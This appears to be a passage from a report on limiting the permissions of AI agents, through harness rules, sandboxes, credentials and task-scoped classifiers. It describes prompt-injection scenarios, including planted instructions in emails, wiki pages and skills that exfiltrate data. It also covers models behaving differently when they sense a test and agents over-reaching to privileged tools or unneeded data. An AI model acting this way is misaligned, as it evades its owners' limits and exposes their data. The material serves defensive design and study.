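An agent may have a long clean record and never have encountered the hazard that matters. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for stopping tests once the probability of a previously unseen failure drops below a chosen threshold. The rule works from the test results because, the paper notes, nobody could set a useful limit on this probability before testing without some assumption about the inputs, since a large enough collection of very rare failures could always remain. But the rule assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so the result would not carry over to a deployment with different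 inputs.

Waiting for rare hazards to arise is also inefficient. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers how to tell whether a model causes harm on one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts only multiplies the odds of the worse rate by 0.77. A targeted test can provide far more evidence. In an illustrative case where an unsafe model fails the test 90% of the time and a safe one fails 10% of the time, a single clean run provides as much evidence as clean results on about 4,400 ordinary prompts. So the owner could learn more about leaks from a few well-designed requests for customers' phone numbers than from months of routine record updates. She would learn nothing from a test that safe and unsafe agents fail equally often, however many times she ran it.

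Attackers make a record of ordinary work even less informative, because they choose the inputs. With 3,000 clean runs, the owner can't rule out that one wording in 1,000 would hijack the agent. If so, an attacker who tried 3,000 random wordings would have a 95% chance of finding one that worked, and could then reuse it. An attacker who learns from each attempt would probably need fewer.

The agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Kaur points out that if a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation, every clean run reflects that single decision, so more runs can add very little evidence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that an agent is no more likely to succeed at a dangerous step in deployment than it was in the audit, which they acknowledge the audit doesn't test. The owner can reduce the risk by mixing invented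 customers with real ones during normal work, which gives the agent fewer clues about which requests are tests.

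## Writing the grant into an agent's permission system

An owner can grant an agent only what her permission system can express, however good her evidence about the agent is. Suppose she has tested an agent on one repository, but her system can allow a tool only everywhere or nowhere. She must then either grant more than her evidence supports or keep approving each call. How often she faces that choice depends on whether she sets the limit in the harness, the sandbox, or the credential that the agent presents to a service.

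### One command in Claude Code

Suppose the agent in the GitHub example, running in Claude Code, has summarised the issues and moved on to the failing build. It tries to run the project's tests with `npm test`. Claude Code compares the command with three lists of rules. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule makes Claude Code request approval, and an allow rule lets the action run without approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first one that matches.

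A more specific rule gets no priority over a broader one. If a user denies every command for Amazon's cloud service and allows one harmless command that lists files, Claude Code blocks the listing too. To block all but that one command, the user has to deny the dangerous ones individually or leave them to an approval prompt.

A rule can cover a whole tool or only a pattern within it. Denying `Bash`, the shell tool, removes it from the model's list of tools. Denying `Bash(git push *)` leaves the shell available but blocks commands that begin with `git push`. When the agent chains commands, a deny rule that matches any one of them blocks the whole chain, but an allow rule for one does not cover the others. The harness enforces these rules, whereas an instruction in the prompt never to push code affects only what the model tries to do. Similar instructions did not protect PocketOS's database.

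If no rule matches `npm test`, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode.

| Mode | What happens to `npm test` |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| acceptEdits | Claude Code asks, because this mode pre-approves only file edits and a few file commands |
| auto (the usual starting mode) | a reviewer model decides |
| dontAsk | Claude Code blocks it |
| bypassPermissions | it runs |

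The mode therefore sets the baseline, and the rules make exceptions to it. Deny rules apply in every mode, and Anthropic also applies ask rules in auto mode, so an organisation can let the reviewer model handle routine commands and still require a person for deployments. On personal machines, though, an add-on that the user installs can override a deny rule. By default, it can't do so where an organisation manages the settings.

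### How far "don't ask again" reaches

In Manual mode, the prompt for `npm test` includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Choosing it creates an allow rule, which Claude Code saves for the repository and applies in every later session there. Because of the asterisk, the rule covers `npm test` with any arguments. By contrast, if the user tells Claude Code to stop asking about a file edit, that approval lasts only until the session ends.

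One might expect the opposite, because a bad edit in a repository with version control is usually easy to revert, while a command can have irreversible effects. The reason is presumably convenience, since developers run the same tests all day. Anthropic limits the risk by offering the lasting option only when the prompt can show everything that option would allow.

The saved rule has no expiry date. A Claude Code rule consists of a tool's name and an optional pattern, with no field for a date or for the model version the user was watching when she approved it. If the vendor replaces the model next month, the rule still applies. An organisation that based a grant on 59 clean runs has to keep a separate record of those runs and the model version that produced them.

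### Refusals reach further than permissions

In Claude Code, one deny rule can block every tool on every connected MCP server. An allow rule has to name the server, although it can then cover all of that server's tools. Claude Code ignores an allow rule written for all servers at once.

The same asymmetry appears elsewhere in the system:

- Claude Cowork has its own shell tool. A rule that denies the whole shell in Claude Code also blocks Cowork's, but a rule that allows a shell command does not carry over.
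- A repository can come with its own permission rules, which a stranger may have written. Claude Code applies the deny rules immediately and the allow rules only after the user has accepted the folder as trusted.
- When a file path is really a link to another file, an allow rule has to match both the link and the file. A deny rule has to match only one of them.

These defaults rest on the assumption that a reason to distrust the agent with one tool may apply to any other, while a reason to trust it applies only to the server or platform where the user granted the permission. This fits the evidence for narrowing many grants after one failure but widening few after one success.

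A server is a reasonable boundary for deciding whose software to trust, but the actions it offers can differ widely in how much harm they can do. A rule that allows everything on the GitHub server treats reading an issue and editing one as equally safe, and it also covers any tool GitHub adds later. A narrower pattern, such as every GitHub tool whose name begins with `get_`, relies on the server's author to name tools accurately.

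The rule is sometimes too strict. Two servers that each offer read-only access to the company's public documentation carry about the same risk, and a good record with one is decent evidence about the other. But the stricter rule only adds one line of configuration, which is acceptable because it avoids opening every server by accident.

In the GitHub example, the more serious limitation is that an allow rule for an MCP tool can't restrict the tool's arguments. A user can allow the tool that reads issues, but the rule can't limit it to one repository. She could enforce that limit with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can block the call. Otherwise, she has to use a token that can access only that repository.

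Similarly, shell permission rules that match a command's text do not reliably limit what the command does, so a firm limit belongs in the sandbox or the credential.

### Codex starts from the sandbox

Codex would treat the same `npm test` differently. By default, it can write only inside the workspace, has no network access, and asks for approval before going beyond those limits. The tests therefore run without approval if they stay within those limits, but Codex asks if they have to download a file. The user decides in advance what the agent can access and does not have to predict every command it will run.

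Some useful commands have to run outside the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends writing a rule for them instead of widening the boundary. On its own machines, OpenAI (2026) allows commands that list and display GitHub pull requests and others that inspect running systems without changing them. Each rule includes a written justification, which is a good habit to copy because someone reviewing the rule a year later can see what it was for. If a user instead approves a type of action when Codex asks, that approval lasts for the session.

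OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a "granular" approval policy with five categories: requests to leave the sandbox, prompts triggered by command rules, prompts from MCP servers, requests for additional permissions, and approvals of scripts that come with skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task). For each category, the user chooses whether Codex asks for approval or automatically rejects the request. Neither setting gives the agent extra autonomy. The policy is mainly useful for making an agent fail quickly when nobody is there to answer.

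The categories sort requests by where they come from, not by how much harm they could do. A prompt about reading a GitHub issue and one about sending an email fall into the same category if both tools come from MCP servers. Codex partly makes up for this by always requiring approval for tools labelled as destructive, but this only works if the people who wrote the tools labelled them correctly.

In November 2026 the two controls were still separate, but their options had changed. On 20 August, Codex dropped its "untrusted" policy, which required approval before any command outside a trusted set. A configuration that still contains it now stops with an error, according to *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*. That is at least safer than silently falling back to a wider setting. An organisation that writes its grants in a vendor's format has to expect occasional changes like this.

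A newer Codex feature, still in beta, lets users define the sandbox in more detail. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that list which paths commands can read or write and which web domains they can contact. For paths, a specific entry overrides a broader one, so a user can block her documents folder but open one project inside it. An allow rule can't do this in Claude Code because of the order in which rules apply. Compared with Claude Code's approach, Codex's makes it easier to start with no access and add what the task needs, but also easier for one person's narrow exception to undo another's broad prohibition. That drawback matters more when administrators, project leads and developers all write rules.

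Codex also keeps the folders inside the workspace that hold its own configuration and the repository's version history read-only by default, so an agent with permission to edit the project can't use that permission to rewrite its own limits. OpenAI's cloud version makes the passwords and keys that a user configures for the environment available during set-up, then removes them before the agent starts. That doesn't cover a token saved in an ordinary file, like the one the agent at PocketOS found.

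But these profiles limit only commands run on the user's own machine. Calls to an MCP server go through separate controls, so even with a perfect sandbox, the GitHub tools could still do everything their token allows.

### Limits in the credential

A limit in the credential applies however the agent sends its request. The Model Context Protocol has a standard way of setting such limits, based on OAuth, a widely used system for giving software limited access to an account. It uses named permissions called scopes. The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how an agent obtains them:

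1. The harness contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it requires, for example `files:read`.
2. The harness sends the user to a login page, where she consents. It receives a token that works only for that server.
3. Later, the agent tries to save a file. The server refuses again and names `files:write`.
4. The harness asks for a new token with both scopes, the user consents again, and the harness retries the call.

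The last two steps are called step-up authorization. They let an agent start with little access and request more when it needs it, which suits an agent whose next action nobody can fully predict. The server should ask for all the scopes an operation needs at once, so the user doesn't get several prompts for a single action.

Step-up only adds scopes, however. The harness is supposed to request the old scopes together with the new one, so an agent that needed to write a single file can keep writing for as long as the token lasts. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as support for long tasks that need additional privileges. It spares users from granting the same scope twice, but access tends to grow over a session whether or not the agent still needs it.

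The name may also mislead people about how much a person is involved. WorkOS gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database three hours after its user granted the necessary scope. The request goes ahead because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient. Consenting to a scope widens the agent's access, but the protocol has no standard way for the server to require that a person confirm an action first, so any later request for approval has to come from the harness.

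How finely scopes divide access depends on the server: one might define a scope for each repository, and another might have a single scope for everything. Authorization is also optional. Servers that run as programs on the user's machine are meant to take credentials from their environment instead, so the limit on access depends entirely on the credential.

On GitHub, a fine-grained token can restrict an agent to chosen repositories, which Claude Code's allow rules can't do. GitHub checks the token on every request, whether the request comes from an MCP tool or the shell. But a token can only permit or refuse a request, so the owner also needs a rule in the harness to make the agent ask before merging a change.

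A personal token also makes the agent act as its user. Microsoft warns that teams often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity or a person's, so after an incident the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it. It recommends giving each agent its own identity in the organisation's directory, with a named owner and a written purpose, and never sharing secrets between agents. The roles it suggests are as narrow as "create a draft ticket". Administrators should limit each role by resource, data sensitivity and operation.

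In this scheme, an agent keeps the same identity while its privileges change. An agent repairing builds would normally have read access, receive write access for one repair, and lose it when the work is done. Step-up in MCP doesn't provide this. Microsoft adds that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. It also warns that roles can widen unnoticed, as when a team gives an agent a broad reading role, later wants it to fix what it finds, and grants more access than intended instead of reconsidering the design.

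The mechanisms differ in what they limit and for how long.

| Mechanism | What it sets | Narrowest unit | How long it lasts | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code allow rule | autonomy | one exact command, or one MCP tool with any arguments | until someone deletes it (an approval of file edits ends with the session) | Claude Code |
| Codex approval | autonomy | one action | that action, or the session | Codex |
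| Codex permission profile | access | reading or writing one path, or contacting one web domain | while the profile is active | the operating system and a network filter |
| MCP scope | access | whatever the server defines | until the token expires | the MCP server |
| GitHub fine-grained token | access | reading or writing one kind of content in one repository | until its expiry date | GitHub |
| Agent identity, as Microsoft recommends | access | one operation on one resource | one workflow for temporary roles | every system the agent calls |

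### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance in 2026 clearly rules out unlimited access for agents, but it gives little help with choosing between the widths in that table. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, listing privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the new risks. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out much of what coding agents already do, since most companies would call their private code sensitive.

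NIST is still asking how an organisation can establish least privilege when it can't fully predict an agent's actions (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The paper also asks how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and how to connect an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions. It proposes a demonstration project using existing standards, including OAuth and SCIM, a standard for creating and revoking identities across many systems.

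The paper drew over 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk, still described the project as planned. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (the US government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI) lists both versions as proposed, and the only outline NIST has issued covers predictive AI. An organisation writing grants today therefore has no official template to copy.

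### The GitHub grant at three widths

The agent's first task was to summarise the open issues of one repository. The narrowest useful grant covers that and nothing else.

```
GRANT: summarise issues
  token:           one repository, read issues, expires tonight
  without asking:  list issues, read an issue
  ask first:       nothing
  blocked:         everything else
```

In Claude Code, the owner can't write the last line as a deny rule for all tools, because that rule would override the two permissions above it. She can instead allow the two tools, deny the shell, and use the mode that blocks anything she hasn't approved in advance. Most of the protection comes from the token. A planted instruction in an issue could still spoil the summary, but the agent couldn't read a private repository or post anything publicly.

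A middle width fits the failing build, and the next one, in any repository where a mistake would do about the same harm.

```
GRANT: fix failing builds
  token:           12 private repositories, read and write code,
                   no administration, expires in 30 days
  sandbox:         write inside the project folder, no network,
                   dependencies installed beforehand
  without asking:  edit files, run tests, push to a new branch
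  ask first:       merge into the main branch
  blocked:         change permissions
  model:           the tested version; review the grant if it changes
```

The agent pushes through the GitHub server, so the shell doesn't need network access for that. Installing the dependencies in advance removes the other common reason to give it access. With the shell offline, an instruction hidden in one of those packages couldn't easily get the code sent to an outsider. One record is enough for the agent to work in all 12 repositories, because a bad branch is about as easy to discard in any of them. The line about the model is only a reminder for whoever maintains the grant, since neither the rules nor the token can enforce it.

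The widest version that still has a meaningful limit would cover all of the user's repositories.

```
GRANT: any GitHub work
  token:           all 50 repositories, read and write,
                   no administration, expires in 90 days
  without asking:  every GitHub tool, except as below
  ask first:       any change that outsiders can see
  blocked:         change permissions
```

This agent reads strangers' text, can see private code and can publish, so the "ask first" line is the main protection against a leak like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated. It is also the hardest line to enforce, because whether outsiders can see a change depends on the repository, while an allow rule for a GitHub tool applies to every repository. The owner would need a hook that checks the repository before each change, or a token that can write only to private repositories, with public changes left to a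 person. She should keep the "ask first" line even after the agent has built a long clean record of ordinary work.

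## Setting permissions task by task

An owner who wrote a grant as narrow as the first of those three for every request would spend much of her day doing it. Software could instead work out the permissions from the text of each request before the agent starts. How useful this is depends on how often the software gets the permissions right.

### A classifier that reads the request

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) reports a full test of the idea, using 600 invented requests to agents at a fictional software company with six departments. A language model wrote the requests and then, in a separate step, labelled each one with the permissions it needs, choosing from a list of 15 that includes reading the company wiki, querying the database and emailing outsiders. People can disagree about which permissions a request needs. A reviewer who relabelled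 60 of the requests disagreed with the model about 20 of them, and on a second look sided with the model in 10 cases and with the original human label in 8.

Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The role limit is a fixed list of what each department's agents may ever hold.
- The classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the requests, predicts which permissions the current request needs.
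- The prohibitions break up dangerous combinations, such as database queries with web requests, unless company policy allows that department to combine them.

Noyan measures exposure by giving each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk. An agent that holds all 15 permissions has a total weight of 31.

| What limits the agent | Average weight it still holds | Exposure removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
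| nothing | 31 | 0% |
| role limit | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| role limit and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% |
| role limit, classifier and prohibitions | 4.85 | 84.4% |

Most companies already limit permissions by role, so a fairer measure of the classifier is the share of a role's permissions that it removes, which is 78%.

These percentages don't show whether the system removed the right permissions, since one that refused everything would score 100%. At the recommended setting, the classifier removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks. Adding the role limit raised this to 23%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system must stay below 10%. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain why the classifier exceeded that threshold, because the 95% confidence interval around 21% runs from about 14% to 30%. If an owner gave her agent 20 such tasks a day, about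 four would fail or come back to her to request more permissions.

The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and Noyan sets the minimum score required, which is higher for riskier permissions. She could loosen the classifier by lowering these minimums. She also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, with six examples in its instructions.

| Model and setting | Tasks that lose a necessary permission | Average weight of unnecessary permissions |
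| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained classifier, strictest | 27% | 0.42 |
| Trained classifier, recommended | 21% | 0.53 |
| Trained classifier, loosest | 16% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, same thresholds as recommended | 14% | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 10% | 2.88 |

None of the settings met Noyan's standard, which also required an average precision (the share of granted permissions that are necessary) of at least 90%. But even the loosest setting is far tighter than a role, which by Noyan's figures gives the average task unnecessary permissions with a total weight of more than 15. An owner who can't tolerate many interruptions would therefore do better to loosen the classifier than to go back to roles.

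The prohibitions added nothing because the classifier never let a forbidden combination through. Noyan then removed the classifier to test the prohibitions as a backstop. They reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Data analysts fared worst because their role includes both reading uploaded files and making web requests, so the rule blocked web requests even in 28 tasks that never used an uploaded file. A rule that blocked one permission only after the agent had used the other would have avoided nearly all of this, but Noyan did not test one.

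About a third of the remaining excess, by weight, comes from the permission to read the database, which covers both harmless and sensitive tables. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would help more than improving the classifier. That is plausible, although a longer list of permissions also gives the classifier more chances to leave something out.

### An over-grant and an under-grant

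In one of Noyan's examples, an engineering agent has to summarise a page of the company wiki. The task needs a single low-risk permission, but the role allows twelve others, including database queries and web requests. Suppose someone has planted an instruction on the page to look up customer records and send them to an outside website. An agent with all the role's permissions could do this, but one that the classifier has allowed only to read the wiki could do neither step, even if the instruction completely fooled it.

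The opposite mistake, granting too little, is likely when the agent has to find out what the task involves. Suppose an engineer asks it to look into an alert described in a ticket. The request mentions only a ticket, so the classifier grants only permission to read tickets. The ticket attributes the alert to a recent code change, but the agent can't check this without permission to read the repository and run the code. Noyan acknowledges this limitation. A classifier that sees only the opening request can't anticipate what the agent will learn, and granting everything an investigation might need restores most of the role's permissions. Some narrowing is still possible, since an agent can usually debug a program without permission to post to the company's chat.

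The role limits were also too narrow at first. Noyan drew them up from the company policy, and the generated requests needed a permission outside them 46 times. Engineers, for example, needed to read email from outside. After changes to the limits and the policy, requests went beyond the limits only three times. Real departments presumably have similar gaps between written policy and daily work.

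An organisation can measure its own under-grants before it enforces any restrictions. In what Noyan calls observe-only mode, the agent keeps its full role and the system logs every call that the classifier would have blocked. A few weeks of logs would show how often the classifier would have stopped legitimate work.

The test does not show how the classifier performs under attack, because all 600 requests were legitimate. The classifier reads ordinary text, so if an employee pastes a stranger's email into a request, that email could influence which permissions are granted. The role limit is worth keeping because it caps the damage, even though in ordinary use it removes almost no permissions that the classifier doesn't already remove.

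### Updating permissions during the task

The agent with the ticket needs a system that can extend its permissions when the agent learns something new. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. A language model reads the user's request, writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and proposes new rules after each step. A separate program, a logic solver, checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. Progent applies narrower rules automatically, but wider ones need approval.

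In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email says. At first the agent can only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the rule-writing model proposes access to the inbox and to Slack, and someone approves. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent limits posting to that name without asking anyone. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the rule-writing model too, it may propose letting the agent send email, but that would widen the rules, so the approver can refuse.

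On AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval. The safeguard depends on how well the approver judges those changes, because the legitimate request and the malicious one both came from text in an email. An operator can set Progent to refuse every extension, but the agent in the example would then stop after finding Alice's message. Progent also can't stop an attack that needs no extra permission, such as one that makes the agent post a false summary.

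Other systems limit which tools the agent can see. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide a high-risk tool until the task requires it and a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, an agent can't see the tool for sending email until the recipient has been confirmed. In their tests this blocked every planted instruction that called for a hidden high-risk tool, and agents could still finish tasks that needed such tools. The protection collapsed when the planted text could forge the confirmation. AgenTRIM also restricts the tools available at each step, according to Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*

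*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which derives the authorization from the user's description of the task and doesn't trust the agent at all. This should keep text the agent reads later from widening its authority. A request like the one about Alice's email is difficult for any system of this kind, because the actions the user wants are described in the email rather than in the request.

Enforcing a task's limits seems easier than working out what they should be. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers wrote the permitted actions and resources for each task by hand, and the service checked every request against them. A version that tied the credential to a private key passed all eight of its security checks, which included attempts to use a stolen credential and to exceed the permitted actions. The researchers did not try to infer the limits from text.

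SkillScope examines downloadable skills, which can contain code as well as instructions, before the agent receives any task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for tracking hours of concentrated work. When a user asks for a chart of the past week, the skill also sends the report to an outside Telegram account, along with the computer's network settings and command history.

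SkillScope generates tasks that the skill might serve and runs each one with and without the suspicious action. If the request didn't authorise the action, or the task succeeds without it, SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the action runs only for requests that call for it. Wu and colleagues found unnecessary privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, almost one in ten. In their tests, the rewriting removed 88.56% of the over-privileged actions, and every legitimate task they tried still worked. SkillScope preserved legitimate work better than Noyan's classifier did, but its task is easier because it can run the skill without the action and see what breaks. Noyan's classifier has to predict this from one message.

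### Elastic least privilege

Progent treats every extension alike, whether the agent wants to read one more file or take control of the whole account. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues instead put a price on extensions. Nobody has yet tested the complete scheme. It has five parts:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions that the agent always holds, at no cost.
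- The envelope is the most it can obtain without a change of policy by its owner.
- The ceiling is a set of combinations that it may never have, whatever it can afford.
- A lease is an extra permission with a time limit, which depends on the operation's weight as described earlier.
- The budget pays for leases by the minute and refills steadily.

The price of a permission starts from the same weight, which is 1 for reading and 3 for writing in the paper's example. The system multiplies this by a number that rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

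*s* = 1/(1 − *φ*),

where *φ* is the share of that combination's properties the session already has. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, forbids a combination of three properties. With one of them *φ* is 1/3 and *s* is 1.5, and with two *φ* is 2/3 and *s* is 3. A third would make *s* infinite, so the system refuses the request before calculating any price. Repeated requests also raise the price, which makes a burst of them expensive.

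Parkinson and colleagues apply this to the GitHub agent. It starts with permission to read the issues of a public repository, which already exposes it to untrusted input. The charge for reading the code as well is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds the ability to communicate externally, so the charge for reading and writing together is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, then adds write access for six minutes and gives both back, is charged 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. An agent that asks for both at the start and holds them for 20 minutes is charged 240.

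The properties stay with the session after the permissions have ended, because what the agent read remains in its context. An agent that opens a private file for one minute and then gives up its access could still copy the text into a public comment an hour later. If the "sensitive data" property disappeared with the permission, an agent could acquire the three dangerous properties one after another and leak the file without breaking the rule. The session therefore keeps each property until the system discards the agent's context, and the agent can't start a new session for itself.

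In a simulated attack, a planted instruction makes the agent collect access to private repositories, one a minute. It gets access to eight before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and loses access to them all when the budget runs out about ten minutes later. The system refuses the agent's attempt to publish the code, and refuses again 15 minutes after the private access has ended. The ceiling prevents the leak to the public repository, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read and for how long.

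That limit is fairly loose. An agent that starts with the example's full budget of 600 units and regains 5 a minute could use at most 900 units in an hour. Before any multipliers, that would be enough to read 15 repositories, or write to five, for the whole hour. Copying a secret takes seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend that permissions that could do irreversible harm be kept out of the agent's reach or require approval at each use.

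The guarantees also hold only if every permission passes through the component that issues them. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file, so it would not have been charged for it. The owner also has to set the prices well, because the agent will keep stopping for approval if they are too high and will hardly be restrained if they are too low.

### Do agents choose narrow permissions unprompted?

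Showing an agent the downside of each permission helps only if the agent responds to it. Granting more permissions than a task needs would be less of a concern if agents already chose the least powerful tool that would work. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the 544-scenario test mentioned earlier, in which 6 of 11 agents over-reached more than 30% of the time. In each scenario, the agent has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. For instance, it can change an employee's manager through the normal staff system or by writing directly to the database.

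The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and these failures account for most of the over-reaching. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Overall rates of over-reaching ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

These rates understate the problem because they leave out agents that try each of the three ordinary tools once and then turn to a more powerful one, even though retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models in October, Kimi K2.5 over-reached in 18% of them by the original measure, but used a more powerful tool at some point in 87%.

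Agents also read more than they need. An agent asked for an account balance might also fetch the transaction history. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools for each area. The models called almost exactly the necessary tools when the request was precise, but 2.7 times as many as necessary when it was vague. The researchers counted a call as unnecessary if the user's words did not strictly require it. People who judged a sample of these calls considered 71% unwanted and 12% welcome, so the strict count slightly exaggerates the harm.

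When Zhang and colleagues gave the models a list of exactly the permitted tools, the excess almost disappeared and the models still called 95% of the tools they needed. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were, whereas an employee may never use most of the surplus permissions in a role. This is good evidence for narrow grants even where no attacker is involved. It also shows that narrow grants depend heavily on knowing exactly what a task needs, which Noyan's classifier often got wrong.

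Ordinary safety training doesn't solve this. Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains agents to refuse harmful tasks. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-reaching rose from 50% to 61%. The model had learned to refuse harmful requests, but that doesn't teach it which tool to use when it accepts a task.

Instructions and labels work better. Parkinson and colleagues compared an instruction to use the least privilege necessary with labels giving each tool's type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels are a test of the visible prices in elastic least privilege, but without a budget to enforce them. The table shows how often five models used a more powerful tool at any point.

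| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the over-reaching. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With both labels and the instruction, it tried the first tool again and succeeded. Labels about response time, which is unrelated to privilege, didn't reduce over-reaching in any model, so the effect doesn't come simply from adding text. Labels still worked fairly well in two small models when 30% of the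 values were wrong. This helps owners who label tools roughly, but it also means an agent may follow a false label written by an attacker.

A low rate of over-reaching doesn't always mean the agent chose well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 20% of the scenarios without help, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32%, probably because it includes advice to retry.

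Zhang and colleagues found that models made slightly more unnecessary tool calls when they had to justify each planned call. When the models also had to remove any call they couldn't justify based on the user's words, the amount of personal data they accessed unnecessarily fell by 43%, but the share of necessary tools they called also fell, from 94% to 89%.

Yang and colleagues greatly reduced over-reaching in small models by rewarding them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools and penalising them for escalating too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-reaching fell from 65% to 27%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. Customers of a hosted model can't usually train it this way, but they can easily add an instruction and label their tools. They would still need limits that the agent can't override, since even with both aids Qwen3.5-397B used a more powerful tool than necessary in 39%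 of scenarios.

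## What very fine scopes cost, and what a reviewer model can replace

Someone has to write those limits and keep them correct as people, projects and tools change. The work grows quickly because each dimension of scope multiplies the number of limits.

### Nine thousand cells

Suppose a company runs 20 agents that could each use 15 tools, and it wants a separate decision on 3 operations for each of 10 resources. That makes

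20 × 15 × 3 × 10 = 9,000

cells in its permission table. If someone spends two minutes reviewing each cell every quarter, the reviews take 300 hours, which is more than half of one person's working time. Adding a fourth operation, such as deleting, would add another 3,000 cells and 100 hours.

These figures are invented, and most of the cells would probably be empty. An agent that answers customers doesn't need the build system, and nobody needs to review a permission it doesn't have. If one cell in ten contains a permission, the reviews take 30 hours. But two minutes is short for a review, since the reviewer has to find out whether the agent still uses the permission. Empty cells also create some work, because each one that should have been filled eventually stops a task and somebody has to fix the problem.

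Grouping agents and resources saves far more time than reviewing faster. If the company sorts its agents into 4 roles and its resources into 2 classes by how much harm a mistake would do, the table shrinks to 360 cells and review time falls to 12 hours. Each agent then holds some permissions that only others in its role need. This adds little risk if the classes reflect the potential harm, but it adds a lot if the production database is in the same class as the test copy.

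### Permissions that nobody revisits

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 GitHub repositories and found that 99.8% were over-privileged. Workflows are automated jobs that build, test or publish code. Most only need to read the code, but nearly all of those in the study could also change it.

The figure mostly shows that people leave defaults alone. GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, while GitLab, a competing service, did not do so for the projects it hosted. The figure is weak evidence of what happens to narrow permissions after someone has set them carefully, so it doesn't prove that organisations can't maintain them.

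Huang and Lin's follow-up, *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, gives a better idea of how people behave when a finer setting is available. It compared the same 18,938 workflows in 2022 and 2024, while GitHub was urging developers to restrict permissions.

| Where the workflow sets its permissions | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nowhere, so the default applies | 84.7% | 74.9% |
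| once for the whole workflow | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| separately for each job | 6.3% | 9.5% |

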